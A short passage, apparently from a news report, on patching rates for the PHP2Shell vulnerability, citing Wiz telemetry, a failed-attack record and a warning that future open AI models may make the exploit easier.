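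Ho also predicted that if abilities like these became widely available, makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Wiz, a security firm that monitors customers' machines, found that the number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the organisations originally affected still had at least one vulnerable machine at the end of it. By early November, Wiz had seen no complete, successful PHP2Shell attack in its own data. However, the failed attempts and Hacktron's test suggest that the difficulty of the exploit protected many of the vulnerable machines, and the next open model may make the exploit easier.
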